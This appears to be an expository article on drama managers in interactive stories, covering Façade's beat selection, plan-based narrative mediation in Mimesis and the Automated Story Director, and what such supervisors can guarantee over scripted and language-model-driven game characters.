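# Drama managers as a model for supervising character agents in games

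## What a drama manager is and what it could guarantee

A drama manager is a program that monitors an interactive story during play and changes the story's world or directs its characters to serve the author's aims. Researchers have built drama managers since the early 1990s, and for most of that time the characters spoke lines that a writer had prepared. Some games now use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to generate a character's lines during play. Drama managers could therefore have a new use in supervising characters whose lines no writer has seen in advance.

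Suppose the player is a traveller looking for a letter that is in the locked cellar of an inn. Marta, the innkeeper, has the key. A character agent, a program that chooses what one character says or does, controls Marta. It has her pour drinks, grumble about the weather and defend her property. The author wants the player to find the letter before the magistrate arrives. This is an authorial goal, meaning something the author wants the story to contain, reach, avoid or keep in order, and nothing in Marta's agent refers to it. If the player wanders off to the stables and stays there, the drama manager, which tracks the whole story, might delay the magistrate on the road, have a stable boy mention noises under the inn, or instruct Marta's agent to go out and ask for help with a barrel. Each of these is a manager move. If the player attacks Marta instead, the manager has a harder problem, and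 much of the research concerns that case.

Roberts and Isbell, in *A Survey and Qualitative Analysis of Recent Advances in Drama Management*, list what every drama manager needs: a set of significant story events, called plot points; a set of moves the manager can make; a model of how players respond to those moves; and a model of what the author wants. Finding a letter, for example, could be a plot point. The player model might include the assumption that players tend to investigate strange noises, which may be wrong for any given player.

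### From a hidden playwright to the experience manager

The idea of a drama manager came from the theatre. In the early 1980s Brenda Laurel, a researcher at the games company Atari, planned a room of wraparound screens in which a hidden human "Playwright" would change the images and send in live actors to fit the story to whatever a visitor did. Atari disbanded the research group by early 1984, as 50 Years of Text Games' *1994* recounts, and Laurel continued the work in her 1986 doctoral thesis, which replaced the human playwright with a hypothetical expert system. *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents* (Mateas, 1999) summarises the system as one that would make a structured story happen in spite of interaction.

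Joseph Bates took up the idea at Carnegie Mellon University, where he founded the Oz Project. In 1990, before the software existed, the group tried it out with people. A woman told only to buy a bus ticket walked onto a set representing a bus station. An offstage director, working from a graph of possible outcomes, whispered to the actors around her through headsets. Riedl writes in *A Comparison of Interactive Narrative System Approaches Using Human Improvisational Actors* that participants reported no inconsistencies in how the characters behaved, even though the director sometimes had to be heavy-handed, while outside observers were acutely aware of them. The evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that a person inside a story tolerates steering that a spectator would notice. Games now have spectators as well as players, because players stream and clip their play.

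Bates compared the arrangement to chess. The director and the user take turns, and the director wins if the complete history of the world fits the creator's aesthetic goals. In *Artificial Intelligence and Interactive Art*, Bates (1993) wrote that the director must carry some of the artist's knowledge and serve as "the artist's emissary during interaction", because it has to make choices that artists normally make with great care. In the Oz design, the director could observe everything in the simulated world, alter physical things, induce characters to pursue a course of action, and add or delete characters.

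*Game AI as Storytelling*, by Riedl, Thue and Bulitko, later defined an experience manager as a generalisation of the drama manager. It is a system that tries to push the state of the world towards a structured narrative without reducing the player's *perceived* agency. Because the definition only protects perceived agency, it allows a good deal of covert steering. In many recent systems that use language models, the same component is called a director.

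### Strong story and strong autonomy

Researchers call the tension between the player's freedom and the author's control the narrative paradox. Mateas put it as "Story is predestination; interaction is freedom". Writing a branch for everything the player might do does not scale, because the amount of writing at least doubles at every branching point. Ten two-way choices in a row give 1,024 endings, of which a player sees one. Early systems relied instead on exhaustive sets of local triggers, but these did not scale either, so, as Roberts and Isbell describe it, the job of handling this tension passed to a central manager.

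The narrative paradox is easy to overstate. *Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative* (Clerc, Sallak et al., 2026) treats it as a compromise to measure, and cites work on human-led sessions in which players' sense of agency tended to go together with narrative structure. A player who talks Marta into handing over the key has acted freely and followed the plot. Freedom and plot conflict only when the player does something that would destroy what the author needs.

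Designs differ in how much a central plot controls events. In "strong story" designs, the plot determines what can and cannot happen. In "strong autonomy" designs, there is no plot in advance; characters pursue their own goals, and any story emerges from what they and the player do. Most working systems fall between these extremes.

In *Towards Integrating Plot and Character for Interactive Drama*, Mateas and Stern (2000) argued that strong autonomy suits a tutor or a virtual pet but fits a story character badly. A strongly autonomous agent picks its next action from what it perceives nearby and from its private goals and emotions. If Marta were such an agent, she might sensibly keep her key forever. The right action for a story character also depends on non-local information about the state of the story, including all the other characters and everything that has happened so far.

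Mateas and Stern also expected problems with the natural compromise, in which the characters stay autonomous and a manager occasionally gives them a new goal. The new goal interacts with whatever is already active in the character, often with surprising and unwanted results. For example, Marta's agent may receive the order to hand over the key while it is busy throwing the player out. Reliable guidance needs hooks, which are behaviours that an author builds specifically for the manager to activate and that override the character's other behaviours. Once a character is full of hooks, it is unclear what calling it autonomous adds. In the design they proposed, which led to the interactive drama *Façade*, the manager supplies nearly all of the characters' high-level motivation.

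Riedl's experiment tested the two approaches with people instead of programs. Professional actors improvised a murder mystery. Three played suspects, and a fourth, standing in for the player, was a detective who did not know what had happened. In one condition they worked without guidance. In the other, a director stopped the scene every five minutes, unless a needed fact had already come out, and whispered a fact to one suspect, who had to work it into the performance. The detective named the right culprit in three of the six unguided scenes, always on a troupe's second run, so practice probably helped. Riedl concluded that ideal versions of the two approaches should be nearly indistinguishable in believability and coherence, and that drama management may have the advantage when the experience must contain particular features. There were only nine scenes, and the "agents" had human common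 sense. Still, the result suggests that a manager is useful when an author needs one specific thing to happen, or not to happen, since good actors can produce a decent scene by themselves.

### World states and operations

To say exactly what a manager controls, researchers describe a game as a set of facts and a set of permitted changes. In the notation of Clerc and colleagues, the world state *w* is the set of facts true at a given moment, each with a subject, a relation and an object. Three facts are enough for the inn:

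*w* = { (Marta, alive, true), (Marta, has, key), (cellar, locked, true) }

An operation is a possible change. It has preconditions (*Pre*), facts that it adds (*Add*) and facts that it deletes (*Del*). For "Marta gives the player the key":

*Pre* = { (Marta, alive, true), (Marta, has, key) }
*Add* = { (player, has, key) }
*Del* = { (Marta, has, key) }

The operation applies only if all its preconditions are in the current state, that is, if *Pre* ⊆ *w*. The new state is then

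*w′* = (*w* \ *Del*) ∪ *Add*

or, in words, the old facts minus the deletions plus the additions. Here that gives { (Marta, alive, true), (player, has, key), (cellar, locked, true) }. The operation does not mention the lock, so the cellar stays locked.

Each operation is either a player action, which the player may propose, or a system event, which only the system can trigger. Unlocking the cellar is a player action. The magistrate's arrival is a system event, and so is Marta handing over the key, because the system controls her. The manager is a function that takes the current state and the player's proposal, if there is one, and returns a single applicable operation. It may accept the proposal, ignore it, or replace it with another operation.

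Suppose the player attacks Marta before she has given up the key, and the manager accepts the attack. *w* no longer contains the fact that she is alive, so "Marta gives the player the key" no longer applies. If the author also wrote an operation for taking the key from her body, or for breaking down the door, the story can go on. If not, this is a dead end, a state from which no acceptable ending is reachable. Clerc and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a state short of the goal in which no operation applies. The inn's dead end is harder to spot because the player can still walk between the stables and the bar indefinitely. To detect it, a manager has to search ahead for an ending, not just check that some operation applies.

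### Observe, judge, decide, enforce

In Mateas's account, the Oz drama manager only watches until it recognizes a sequence of activity as a step in the plot. It then evaluates the possible continuations and makes a move. A supervisor can fail at any of the four stages in this cycle.

To *observe* is to find out what has happened. This is easy when the game keeps an explicit world state, but only for the facts the author chose to represent. If the player types a threat to Marta, the threat is not in *w* until some part of the program converts the text into a fact.

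To *judge* is to compare what has happened with the authorial goals. Many systems do this with triggers that fire when the story so far meets a condition. Mateas points out that even an elaborate trigger can depend only on what has already happened. It would detect Marta's death but not what her death rules out later, unless the author had anticipated this.

Next the manager decides what to do, which may be nothing. Roberts and Isbell describe an author who wants the player to enter a building. Blocking the entrance would defeat the purpose, and openly herding the player inside would reveal the author's intent, so the manager might play sounds from inside the building. Subtle moves like this can fail, but more forceful ones are easy to notice.

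To *enforce* is to make the chosen move take effect. The difference between the world and the characters matters most at this step. When the manager rejects the attack on Marta, the rejection is complete because the state does not change. When it instructs a character, the result depends on that character's program. Riedl distinguishes prescribing ("do X") from proscribing ("avoid doing Y"), but in both cases a semi-autonomous agent still works out the details, so the scene can go wrong even if the manager got every earlier step right.

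### Characters that run on a language model

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to estimate which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. To write a reply, it computes a probability for every piece in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Developers train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. To turn it into Marta, a developer writes a description of who she is, how she talks and what she must keep to herself, and places it before the dialogue, which the model then continues. The model generates Marta's lines during play, so there is no stored list of them to check. The choice of words is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. An instruction makes some replies much less likely but not impossible, and a persistent player can make them more likely again because the player's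 words enter the same input as the developer's.

A drama manager therefore can't assume that what a character says matches the game state *w*. The model has the contents of *w* only if the game puts them into its input, and its reply changes *w* only if another program translates the reply into an operation. AI Dungeon, a text adventure that a language model writes as it goes, has no such state, and Clerc and colleagues note that anyone applying their formalism to it would have to reconstruct one from the generated text. Mateas and Stern's objection also applies more strongly here. Their remedy was to build hooks into the character, but the usual way to redirect a language model in mid-conversation is to add more text, which competes with all the text already there.

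### Three kinds of guarantee

A guarantee is a property that holds in every playthrough that meets stated assumptions. A property that holds in 999 playthroughs out of 1,000 has a good success rate but is not guaranteed. Roberts and Isbell ask for something similar, which they call soundness. They want verifiable claims about the whole system, not only about the technique inside it. For example, a search procedure may provably find the best move according to its model of the player, but the game can still fail because players do not behave like the model. Riedl and colleagues observe that no manager can guarantee one fixed sequence of events while the player is free to act. Any guarantee must therefore hold for every sequence the manager allows.

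A drama manager could guarantee that the story can still finish. If an ending is reachable from the opening state, and the manager rejects every operation that would make all endings unreachable, then an ending stays reachable whatever the player tries. This assumes that the world state is accurate, that every change passes through the manager, and that the search for endings is exhaustive, which are hard conditions to meet in a large game. Even then, the story might never finish. If the only remaining route to an ending requires the player to unlock the cellar, the player may never do so. To guarantee that the story *will* finish, the author must supply system events that bring about an ending without the player's help, which takes away some of the player's freedom.

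Another guarantee is that the facts stay consistent, for instance that the key never has two holders. If this is true at the start and every operation preserves it, it is true in every state the game can reach. The formula for *w′* doesn't ensure this by itself. If an author writes "Marta gives the player the key" and forgets to delete the fact that Marta has it, both of them hold the key. The guarantee also covers only stored facts. A Marta played by a language model can tell the player that she threw the key in the river while *w* still records it as hers. A player who believes her may give up on the cellar, and then the story is stuck even though the player could still reach an ending.

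The last guarantee is that forbidden content never appears. This is simple for events, because an event can't happen if no operation can cause it. An editor can read every line of prepared dialogue, though a harmless line may still appear at a terrible moment. Generated dialogue can't be read in advance, so the guarantee depends on checking each reply before it reaches the player. A program can always block an exact list of words, but players and models can both express a forbidden idea in permitted words. Recognising the idea requires judging meaning, usually with another statistical model that makes its own errors, so the developer can offer only a success rate. Restricting the model to lines that a writer has approved restores the guarantee, but it gives up the open conversation that was the reason for using a language model.

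## Façade: choosing the next scene for scripted characters

In *Façade*, the player can type anything to the two characters, but they speak only scripted lines recorded by actors. Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern released it as a free download in July 2005, and Roberts and Isbell call its drama manager arguably the most famous. The player is an old friend of Grace and Trip, a married couple in their early thirties, and visits them for drinks on an evening when their marriage is falling apart. The player can walk around their apartment, pick things up, and hug or kiss the hosts. A session lasts about twenty minutes and usually ends with the couple splitting up, but they may also reconcile or throw the player out.

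The program keeps a few running scores. One tracks whether the player seems to be siding with Trip or with Grace. Others track how far the conversation has gone into touchy topics such as sex and divorce, how much Trip and Grace have come to understand about their own problems, and how tense the evening has become. The player never sees these scores. Mateas and Stern (2008) explain in *Writing Façade* that the characters act out each change instead.

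### From typed text to a discourse act

Hand-written rules label each remark with one or more *discourse acts*, which describe what the remark does in the conversation, such as agreeing, thanking, flirting, criticising or referring to a topic. The finished game has about thirty of these acts.

*Natural Language Understanding in Façade* gives "Hello Grace" as an example. One rule finds "hello" anywhere in the text and records a greeting. Another finds "grace" and records a mention of Grace. A third combines the two into the act "greet Grace". A rule that recognises an idiom such as "fat chance" can also delete those words so that other rules don't react to them separately. Mateas and Stern wrote about 800 rules of this kind, which ran in 300 milliseconds or less on an ordinary computer of the time.

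The labels discard the player's tone and most of the literal meaning. Mateas and Stern chose loose rules, which produce more false matches but miss fewer remarks that deserve a response. They preferred characters who get some meaning out of most remarks to characters who keep answering "huh?". Text that matches no rule gets a catch-all label for input the system could not understand.

A second set of rules determines what the act means at this point in the evening. After Trip suggests a cocktail, both "thanks" and a hug count as accepting it. Wardrip-Fruin (2008) points out in *EP 8.5*, a section of a book draft posted online for comment, that thanking and agreeing call for different replies after Grace criticises her own decorating.

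### What a beat contains

The drama manager in *Façade* chooses among *beats*, which are small scenes of about a minute on one topic, such as what to drink or how Grace has redecorated. Screenwriters use the word for a single action and reaction. A beat in *Façade* is a kind of storylet, a piece of story content with a condition for when it can be used. Some later systems use storylets to trigger generated text.

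Each beat has a default course, which plays through to the end even if the player does nothing. In the drinks beat, Trip brings up drinks, suggests something fancy while boasting a little, and waits a few seconds. Grace then proposes something plainer and mocks him, and they wait again. Finally, both react to what the player chose, and Trip starts pouring.

Small procedures called handlers can respond to discourse acts by inserting a reaction, dropping or reordering later steps, or ending the beat early. If the player mentions divorce while Trip is talking about martinis, a handler stops Trip, the couple exchange a few lines about divorce, and Trip returns to the drinks with a line written for that transition. Every step has a marked point by which its gist has come across. If the interruption comes before that point, the characters repeat the step in other words.

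Most of Façade's writing consists of *joint dialogue behaviours*, exchanges of one to five lines that last a few seconds and include both characters' gestures and expressions. Mateas and Stern report in *Structuring Content in the Façade Interactive Drama Architecture* that there are about 2,500 of these and 27 beats. A player meets around 15 beats in one session and sees at most a quarter of the material.

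### Choosing the next beat

The drama manager is inactive most of the time, running only when a beat finishes or breaks off. Handlers inside the beats supervise the characters from minute to minute. Mateas and Stern divided the work this way because the logic for ordering individual lines varied too much from scene to scene for one general procedure to handle.

*Integrating Plot, Character and Natural Language Processing in the Interactive Drama Façade* (Mateas and Stern, 2003) describes how the drama manager selects the next beat. The manager first discards every beat that the player has already seen or whose preconditions are false. It then keeps only the beats with the highest priority, so an author can put an urgent scene ahead of all others. Finally, it scores each remaining beat by how well it fits the authors' predefined tension curve, which rises to a climax and then falls.

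Suppose tension now stands at *T*₀, the current stretch of the curve ends at *T*₁, and *n* beats remain before that point. The ideal change per beat is

*s* = (*T*₁ − *T*₀) / *n*

A beat that would change tension by Δ*T* receives

score = exp(−|*s* − Δ*T*|)

where exp(*x*) is the constant *e* (about 2.72) raised to the power *x*. A perfect fit scores 1, and the score shrinks quickly as the fit gets worse. The manager multiplies each score by a weight that the author has set and makes a random draw in proportion to the results.

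For example, suppose tension is 1 and the target is 4, with three beats left to play, so the ideal change per beat is 1. Of three candidates for the next beat, the first would raise tension by 1, the second would leave it unchanged, and the third would raise it by 3. Their scores are 1, 0.37 and 0.14, so with equal weights their chances of selection are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If the second beat is an argument about a holiday in Italy, and the author has doubled its weight for players who have already mentioned Italy, its chance rises to about 39 per cent for those players. The player therefore influences the plot without seeing a menu of choices.

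The procedure fails if no beat's preconditions hold, or if the available beats fit so badly that tension drifts away from the curve. During development, Mateas and Stern treat either failure as a sign that the author needs to change some beats or write more. The selection rule does not look ahead for an ending, so it can reach a dead end. Authors guard against this by writing enough beats with loose enough preconditions.

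Most beats in *Façade* don't depend on one another, so Trip and Grace can argue about Italy, their parents and the sofa in any order without contradicting themselves. Mateas and Stern also matched the tone of the lines to the current tension and to the side the player seems to be on. They report that players often saw causal links between events where none existed.

### What Trip and Grace decide for themselves

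The characters run on ABL (A Behavior Language), which Mateas and Stern developed for the project. An ABL program is a collection of behaviours, each a short procedure for reaching a goal. *A Behavior Language for Story-based Believable Agents* (Mateas and Stern, 2002) gives the example of a character who has to open a door. One behaviour is to walk over and open it. Another, available only when the character is far away, is to shout for the visitor to come in. If nobody has come in after ten seconds, the shouting behaviour fails and the character walks to the door instead.

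The characters' autonomy consists mostly of activities such as following the player around the room while they talk. Trip may also go behind the bar early to get the glasses ready, or fiddle with an advice-giving toy for several beats. These long-running independent activities account for about 1 per cent of the joint dialogue behaviours. Dialogue is a shared task, in which a joint goal pairs a behaviour for Trip with one for Grace. When he boasts about his martinis, for example, her behaviour includes the look she gives him.

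Neither character can refuse a beat, because the beat supplies the behaviours they act with. The manager adds these behaviours to their programs when the beat begins and removes them when it ends. Trip's program has no separate wishes against which he could weigh an order to offer drinks, and his quarrel with Grace over the drinks is the scene itself. Mateas and Stern decided that he would be in no mood to serve anyone once the evening had become very tense, and they made this a restriction on when the beat can occur, which the manager uses when it chooses the next beat.

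An action can still fail, for instance if the animation software cannot carry it out, and ABL then tries another behaviour. A beat can also break off because the player won't go along with it. It then signals this to the manager, which chooses a different beat. These failures give the manager information about the performance, but Trip still has no will of his own.

Wardrip-Fruin regards this as an advance, because earlier projects had treated characters as independent beings that had to sense and react to one another, even when their authors wanted a coordinated performance. In a comment on *EP 8.6* (Wardrip-Fruin, 2008), the game developer Richard Evans objected that characters can be both autonomous and coordinated, and that autonomy would give more variation for the same amount of writing. Wardrip-Fruin agreed that the balance should be a design decision, and Stern said in the same discussion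 that he would like more independent behaviour in future projects. For an author who needs control, though, the arrangement in *Façade* has the obvious advantage that the manager can direct the characters without having to persuade them.

### A martini and a couch

Mateas and Stern print part of a session with a player who chose the name Brenda. Trip suggests a martini, and Grace tells him not to get too worked up about drinks. Brenda types "sure, a martini sounds great". The rules could label this as agreement, because of "sure", or as a positive exclamation, because of "great". In the drinks beat, both labels count as agreeing with Trip.

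The next step of the beat begins with Trip's response, and the authors wrote different openings for agreement, disagreement, requests for other drinks and evasive answers. Each opening has several sets of wordings, chosen according to how tense the evening is and whose side Brenda seems to be on. Trip says "Beautiful!" and trots over to the bar. Grace then asks whether Brenda might prefer juice or mineral water, a question she would have asked in some form whatever Brenda had typed. The player gets an immediate, sensible reply, and the scene continues on its planned course.

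A few moments later the couple are arguing about the furniture, and Brenda, who has been defending Grace's taste, types that the couch looks sexy. Trip replies that he will have to turn up the thermostat if they are going to talk about sex. Grace tells him that it isn't funny, and Brenda types "Oops." Mateas and Stern do not call this an error, and Trip's reply works well enough as a joke. But Brenda's remark was about the couch, and the rules have a label for that topic too. The game responded to the topic of sex instead, presumably because of the word "sexy".

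The characters' lines about sex have three levels, and each time the player raises the topic, the next level becomes available. Pushing a touchy topic too far can make the characters change their minds about whose side the player is on. Reactions can also raise the tension score, which affects the choice of later beats, and a beat halfway through the drama has Trip and Grace bring up provocative things the player said earlier. A misreading can therefore affect the drama after the awkward reply, because the manager keeps making correct calculations from the false fact it stored.

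When the rules can't interpret what the player types, the characters deflect with vague replies. Mateas and Stern made them self-absorbed partly so that they could ignore a remark and still seem in character. Wardrip-Fruin reproduces a transcript from a player who otherwise behaved normally but typed only "Brains!!", like a zombie. When the player answers the phone and says the word several times, Trip's mother decides she has the wrong number, and the drama continues almost as normal.

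### What failed

Mateas and Stern informally estimate that the game fails to understand the player about 30 per cent of the time. If the failures were independent, fewer than three players in a hundred would get through ten remarks without one. That fits Wardrip-Fruin's experience. In every session where he tried to play as expected, some normal remark produced a reaction so odd that he started thinking about the software. But failures felt less frequent to him than the estimate suggests, because the game deflects and recovers so well.

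Mateas and Stern also estimate that when the player acts, the characters' response is immediate, meaningful and specific to the situation about 25 per cent of the time. It is slower or more generic about 40 per cent of the time and shallower still another 25 per cent. In the remaining 10 per cent there is little or no response. The developers are judging their own work, though their estimates are unflattering. They attribute the weaker responses mainly to not having written enough material.

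The shortage affected the drama manager most. In 2003 Mateas and Stern planned about 200 beats, but the finished game has 27. Thousands of orderings are possible in principle, but few make a meaningfully different story because the beats are mostly independent. The final scores select one of five endings, and the way each scene plays out varies a good deal. Even so, Mateas and Stern concluded that they had given players far less influence over the plot than they had hoped, and that they had not made full use of the manager. *Façade* is therefore weaker evidence for tension-curve sequencing than its fame suggests, because the manager had so few beats to choose from.

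Players also found it hard to tell how they were doing, especially in the second half, where the aim is to help Trip and Grace understand themselves. Players expected more intelligence than the characters had, because a collapsing marriage can bring up almost anything and they could type whatever they wanted in the text box.

### The guarantee and its price

All of Trip and Grace's speech comes from stored recordings, so they cannot say anything that was not recorded. This holds whatever the player types and whichever beat the manager selects, even if the rules misread the input badly. The guarantee is unusually strong because it does not depend on the supervisor working properly.

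It covers the words but not their timing, as the reply about the couch showed. It also doesn't cover what the player types, which appears on screen like a subtitle, so someone streaming the game could show an audience text that no writer approved.

According to the developers' papers, the authoring took about three person-years, on top of building the software. In his comments on Wardrip-Fruin's draft, Stern later put the whole project at six person-years, with about three quarters going into the architecture and methods and less than two person-years into the beats. If twenty minutes of play use at most a quarter of the material, the game contains at least eighty minutes of it. At three person-years, that is up to two weeks of one person's work per minute. Stern thought that two trained people could now make an equivalent drama in under a year, which would still be a long time for a story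 set in one apartment.

The other drawback is misunderstood input. Wardrip-Fruin discusses avoiding this by letting players choose discourse acts directly instead of typing. The game would then always have the right label, but players would have to learn its categories, and talking to Trip and Grace would lose much of its appeal. A language model could probably interpret typed text better than 800 hand-written rules can. If it were used only for that, it could still mistake a compliment about a couch for a remark about sex, but the characters would still speak only approved lines, which would take as much work to write as before.

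## Mimesis and the Automated Story Director: repairing the plot when the player breaks it

The manager in *Façade* chooses one scene at a time and does not look ahead to an ending. Mimesis, which researchers at North Carolina State University built on the commercial shooting game Unreal Tournament, plans a whole story before play begins, including the player's part. The player hasn't seen this story and can depart from it at any moment. Young and Riedl, in *Towards an Architecture for Intelligent Control of Narrative in Interactive Virtual Worlds*, describe a component called the Mediator, which receives each of the player's commands before the game carries it out. If the player turns a nuclear reactor's control dial to a setting that would overload the reactor, and the rest of the story needs the reactor working, the Mediator can make the dial jam.

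This technique is known as narrative mediation. Riedl, Saretto and Young (2003) presented it at a conference on software agents in *Managing interaction between users and agents in a multi-agent storytelling environment*. Harris (2005) defines its terms exactly in *Proactive Mediation in Plan-Based Narrative Environments*, a master's thesis from the same university.

### Story plans and causal links

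A story plan is a set of steps with constraints on their order. Each step is an action that a character or the player takes, and it has preconditions and effects. Steps that don't affect one another can happen in any order.

A causal link joins a step *s*₁, which makes a fact *e* true, to a later step *s*₂, which needs *e* to be true. If *e* was true from the beginning, the link starts at the opening state instead. *e* has to stay true until *s*₂ happens. A plan is sound when every precondition of every step has a causal link and no other step can undo the linked fact before the step that needs it.

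Suppose a guard at a town gate has to give the player a letter that warns of an attack. Leaving out locations, the plan has three steps:

1. The captain gives the guard the letter.
2. The guard gives the player the letter.
3. The player shows the letter to the mayor.

Step 2 has the preconditions (guard, alive, true) and (guard, has, letter). These are the links that matter here:

- opening state → step 2, for the fact (guard, alive, true)
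- step 1 → step 2, for the fact (guard, has, letter)
- step 2 → step 3, for the fact (player, has, letter)

A planner, the program that builds such plans, can find this one by working backwards. It starts from the ending, in which the mayor knows about the attack, and looks for an operation that would bring this about. It then does the same for that operation's preconditions, and continues until every precondition is either true at the start or the effect of an earlier step.

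### What counts as breaking the plot

Harris sorts the player's actions into three classes. Showing the letter to the mayor is *constituent*, because the plan contains that step and assigns it to the player. Buying a pie from a market stall is *consistent*, because the plan doesn't include it and no link depends on anything the purchase changes. Most player actions are consistent.

An action is *exceptional* if it is outside the plan and would make a linked fact false while a later step still needs it. In the notation for operations, an action *a* outside the plan is exceptional if *Del*(*a*) contains the fact *e* of some link from *s*₁ to *s*₂ and *a* would happen between *s*₁ and *s*₂.

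The same action can change class as the story progresses. Killing the guard is exceptional while he still has the letter to deliver. Once he has delivered it, no remaining step in the plot depends on him, so killing him is consistent.

### The player attacks the guard

The captain has given the guard the letter, and the player draws a sword. The action "The player kills the guard" would delete the fact (guard, alive, true). The link from the opening state to step 2 depends on that fact, and step 2 has not happened yet. The Mediator must therefore handle an exception before the game shows the blow landing.

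One response is intervention, in which the system replaces the player's action with a version that fails. Authors write these versions, called failure modes, in advance. Here the failure mode is "the player swings and misses", which adds and deletes no facts. The guard is still alive and all the links hold, so he can hand over the letter as planned, even though the player has just tried to kill him. An author who wants the guard to react to the attack must add a fact such as (guard, trusts, player) and make it a precondition of step 2. A missed swing would then have to delete that fact, which would make the failure mode exceptional too.

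A good failure mode gives the player a reason for the failure. Harris describes an adventure in which Indiana Jones reaches for a golden idol that sits on a trap. A colleague grabs his wrist and warns him, which protects the plot and tells the player something useful.

The other response is accommodation. The guard dies and the planner repairs the story. Step 2 is now impossible, so nothing supplies the fact (player, has, letter) that step 3 needs. The planner searches for another operation with that effect and finds "the sergeant gives the player the letter". For this the sergeant must have it, and "the sergeant takes the letter from the guard's body" would see to that. Its preconditions are that the guard is dead and has the letter, and both are now true. The repaired plan is:

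1. The sergeant takes the letter from the guard's body.
2. The sergeant gives the player the letter.
3. The player shows the letter to the mayor.

The repair works only because the author wrote an operation for taking things from the dead. The resulting story is somewhat unconvincing, since the sergeant does a favour for his colleague's killer. The planner checks whether he *can* deliver the letter, but it can check whether he would want to only if the author has given it a model of motives.

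When a player's action would break the plot, Young and Riedl's planner either makes a new plan or causes the action to fail. It chooses by comparing the computation a new plan requires with the damage a failed action does to the player's sense of agency.

### A tree of alternative plots

Replanning can take too long to do while the player waits, so the system prepares its responses in advance. It goes through the plan, finds every interval in which a player action could break a link, and stores at least one response where it can find one. An accommodation is a complete new plan with links of its own, which the player can also break, so the system repeats the analysis for that plan. The results form a tree, with the original story at the root and a branch for each accommodation. For the guard and the letter, part of the prepared material might look like this:

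| Player's action | When it happens | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Kills the guard | Before he receives the letter | The captain gives the letter to the sergeant, who brings it to the player |
| Kills the guard | While he has the letter | The sergeant takes it from the body and brings it to the player |
| Kills the guard | After he has delivered the letter | None needed |
| Kills the sergeant | While he is bringing the letter | The blow misses, because nobody else can deliver it |

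Killing the guard leads to different plots depending on where the letter is. Killing the sergeant adds no branch because intervention keeps the current plan. A designer can also use intervention to stop the tree from growing forever. Zocalo, the successor to Mimesis that Harris worked on, starts play as soon as its interventions are ready and computes the slower accommodations during play.

In all of these approaches, the system still responds only at the last moment. Harris imagines a player who besieges a castle, captures the nobleman inside, and then finds that every swing of the sword misses. The system let the player work toward something it was going to block. In *proactive mediation*, the system guesses what the player is trying to do and changes the story before the player reaches that point.

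In Harris's test case, the player is a spy, and the plot requires her boss to catch her searching his office. She decides to sabotage the lift he takes every morning. The program found five ways to save the scene. It could jam the door of the room with the lift controls, or post a guard there. It could have her accomplice give her a key that opens only the office, or hold back the master key until the boss had reached his floor. It could also let her break the lift and have the boss take the stairs. Each option took between 0.01 and 1.2 seconds to compute. However, Harris supplied the guess about her intentions as an input, and left recognising a real player's intentions to other software.

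### A director that never says no

*Dynamic Experience Management in Virtual Worlds for Entertainment, Education, and Training* (Riedl, Stern and colleagues, 2008) describes the Automated Story Director, which relies on accommodation and never uses intervention, so every player action succeeds. An author writes one ideal story and marks the situations, called islands, that every version of it should pass through. The director generates the alternative versions.

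The Automated Story Director was first built for a military training prototype in which the player is a captain keeping order in a foreign marketplace. Hasan, a merchant who seems friendly, gets a bomb from an accomplice, Ayad, and plants it. The bomb is a dud, but it fills the market with smoke and panic. The panic is an island, a state the plot must pass through, because the trainee is there to practise restoring order.

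An observant trainee may spoil this by arresting Hasan. If Hasan doesn't have the bomb yet, a magistrate releases him and the plot resumes. If the trainee searches him and finds the bomb, Hasan counts as a criminal and the magistrate can't release him. Ayad then uses the arrest to start a riot, which causes the panic by other means. If the trainee finds the planted bomb and has it disarmed, Hasan fetches another. The supply of bombs is limited, and one later branch uses a sniper.

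The director tries the smallest repair first. It keeps all the remaining steps and looks for new ones that would restore the missing fact. If there are none, it also drops the steps that depended on that fact, but keeps the islands. Next it drops the dependent islands too. If the plan still can't be repaired, the director discards it and tries other endings, which the author has ranked in advance. If none of those is reachable, the director stops managing the story and the characters carry on by themselves.

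The tree for the marketplace had more than 2,000 plans, most of which differed from another plan in only one or two details. At any point, the player had an average of nearly three ways to disrupt the current plan. Riedl and colleagues limited the tree to five player-forced plot changes per session. They admit that the preference for small repairs makes the stories repetitive, and that some users found the repeated bomb-planting absurd or frustrating. Planners also search for efficient ways to reach a state, which often produces dull plots.

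The system does save considerable labour, though. The team moved it to a text version of Little Red Riding Hood in three weeks. A programmer wrote the operations in a couple of days, and most of the remaining time went into the characters. This version was far smaller than *Façade*, but its author had to write only one plot.

### Giving orders to characters with lives of their own

In Mimesis, the characters perform the steps of the plan. The Automated Story Director turns the steps into instructions for semi-autonomous characters, who work out the details themselves. For example, "Hasan plants the bomb" becomes a goal for Hasan's agent. When the agent achieves the goal, it reports back, and the director marks the step as done and issues the next instruction.

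The director also uses the plan's causal links to determine what the character agents may not do. Each link from a finished step (or the opening state) to an unfinished one represents a fact that has to stay true for now, so the director forbids the characters to disturb it. In the story of the letter, once the guard has it, the captain's agent may not kill the guard, and the guard's agent may not give the letter to a passing friend. Only the player is allowed to break the plan. Some later systems instead remove dangerous character actions before play begins.

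Between instructions from the director, each character draws on a stock of everyday activities. When one activity finishes, the others bid to run next, and the agent chooses at random, weighted by bid strength. The strength of a bid depends on things like the time of day and what the character remembers doing. A merchant might unlock his store, unpack some boxes and chat with his assistant until the director gives him a plot instruction. The plot behaviours are more tightly scripted, and authors add them to the character before play. These are the hooks that Mateas and Stern asked for, and the team wrote them in ABL, the language *Façade* uses.

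If a character cannot comply, the outcome depends on the reason. The director represents Hasan's arrest as a fact, (Hasan, detained, true), so if the player has him arrested, it switches to a plan that accounts for this. But Hasan might also get stuck behind a cart. Riedl and colleagues ask story authors to write several methods for reaching the same goal, so he may have another way round. If every method fails, they describe no message his agent could send to report the failure, and the director would keep waiting for news of a bomb. They do provide a timer for steps that depend on the player. In Little Red Riding Hood, the player is the hunter, and if he takes too long to kill the Wolf, the director changes the plot. Mimesis has a more general safeguard, a small monitoring process for every action that runs until the expected effects appear or the action has clearly failed.

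A language-model character would need that kind of monitoring even more. Hasan's agent is programmed to obey prohibitions, but a language model might still attempt a forbidden action, so the game must also block it.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Mediation can keep an ending reachable while letting some plot-breaking actions succeed. Constituent and consistent actions leave the rest of the plan intact, and an exceptional action either fails or moves the story to another sound plan.

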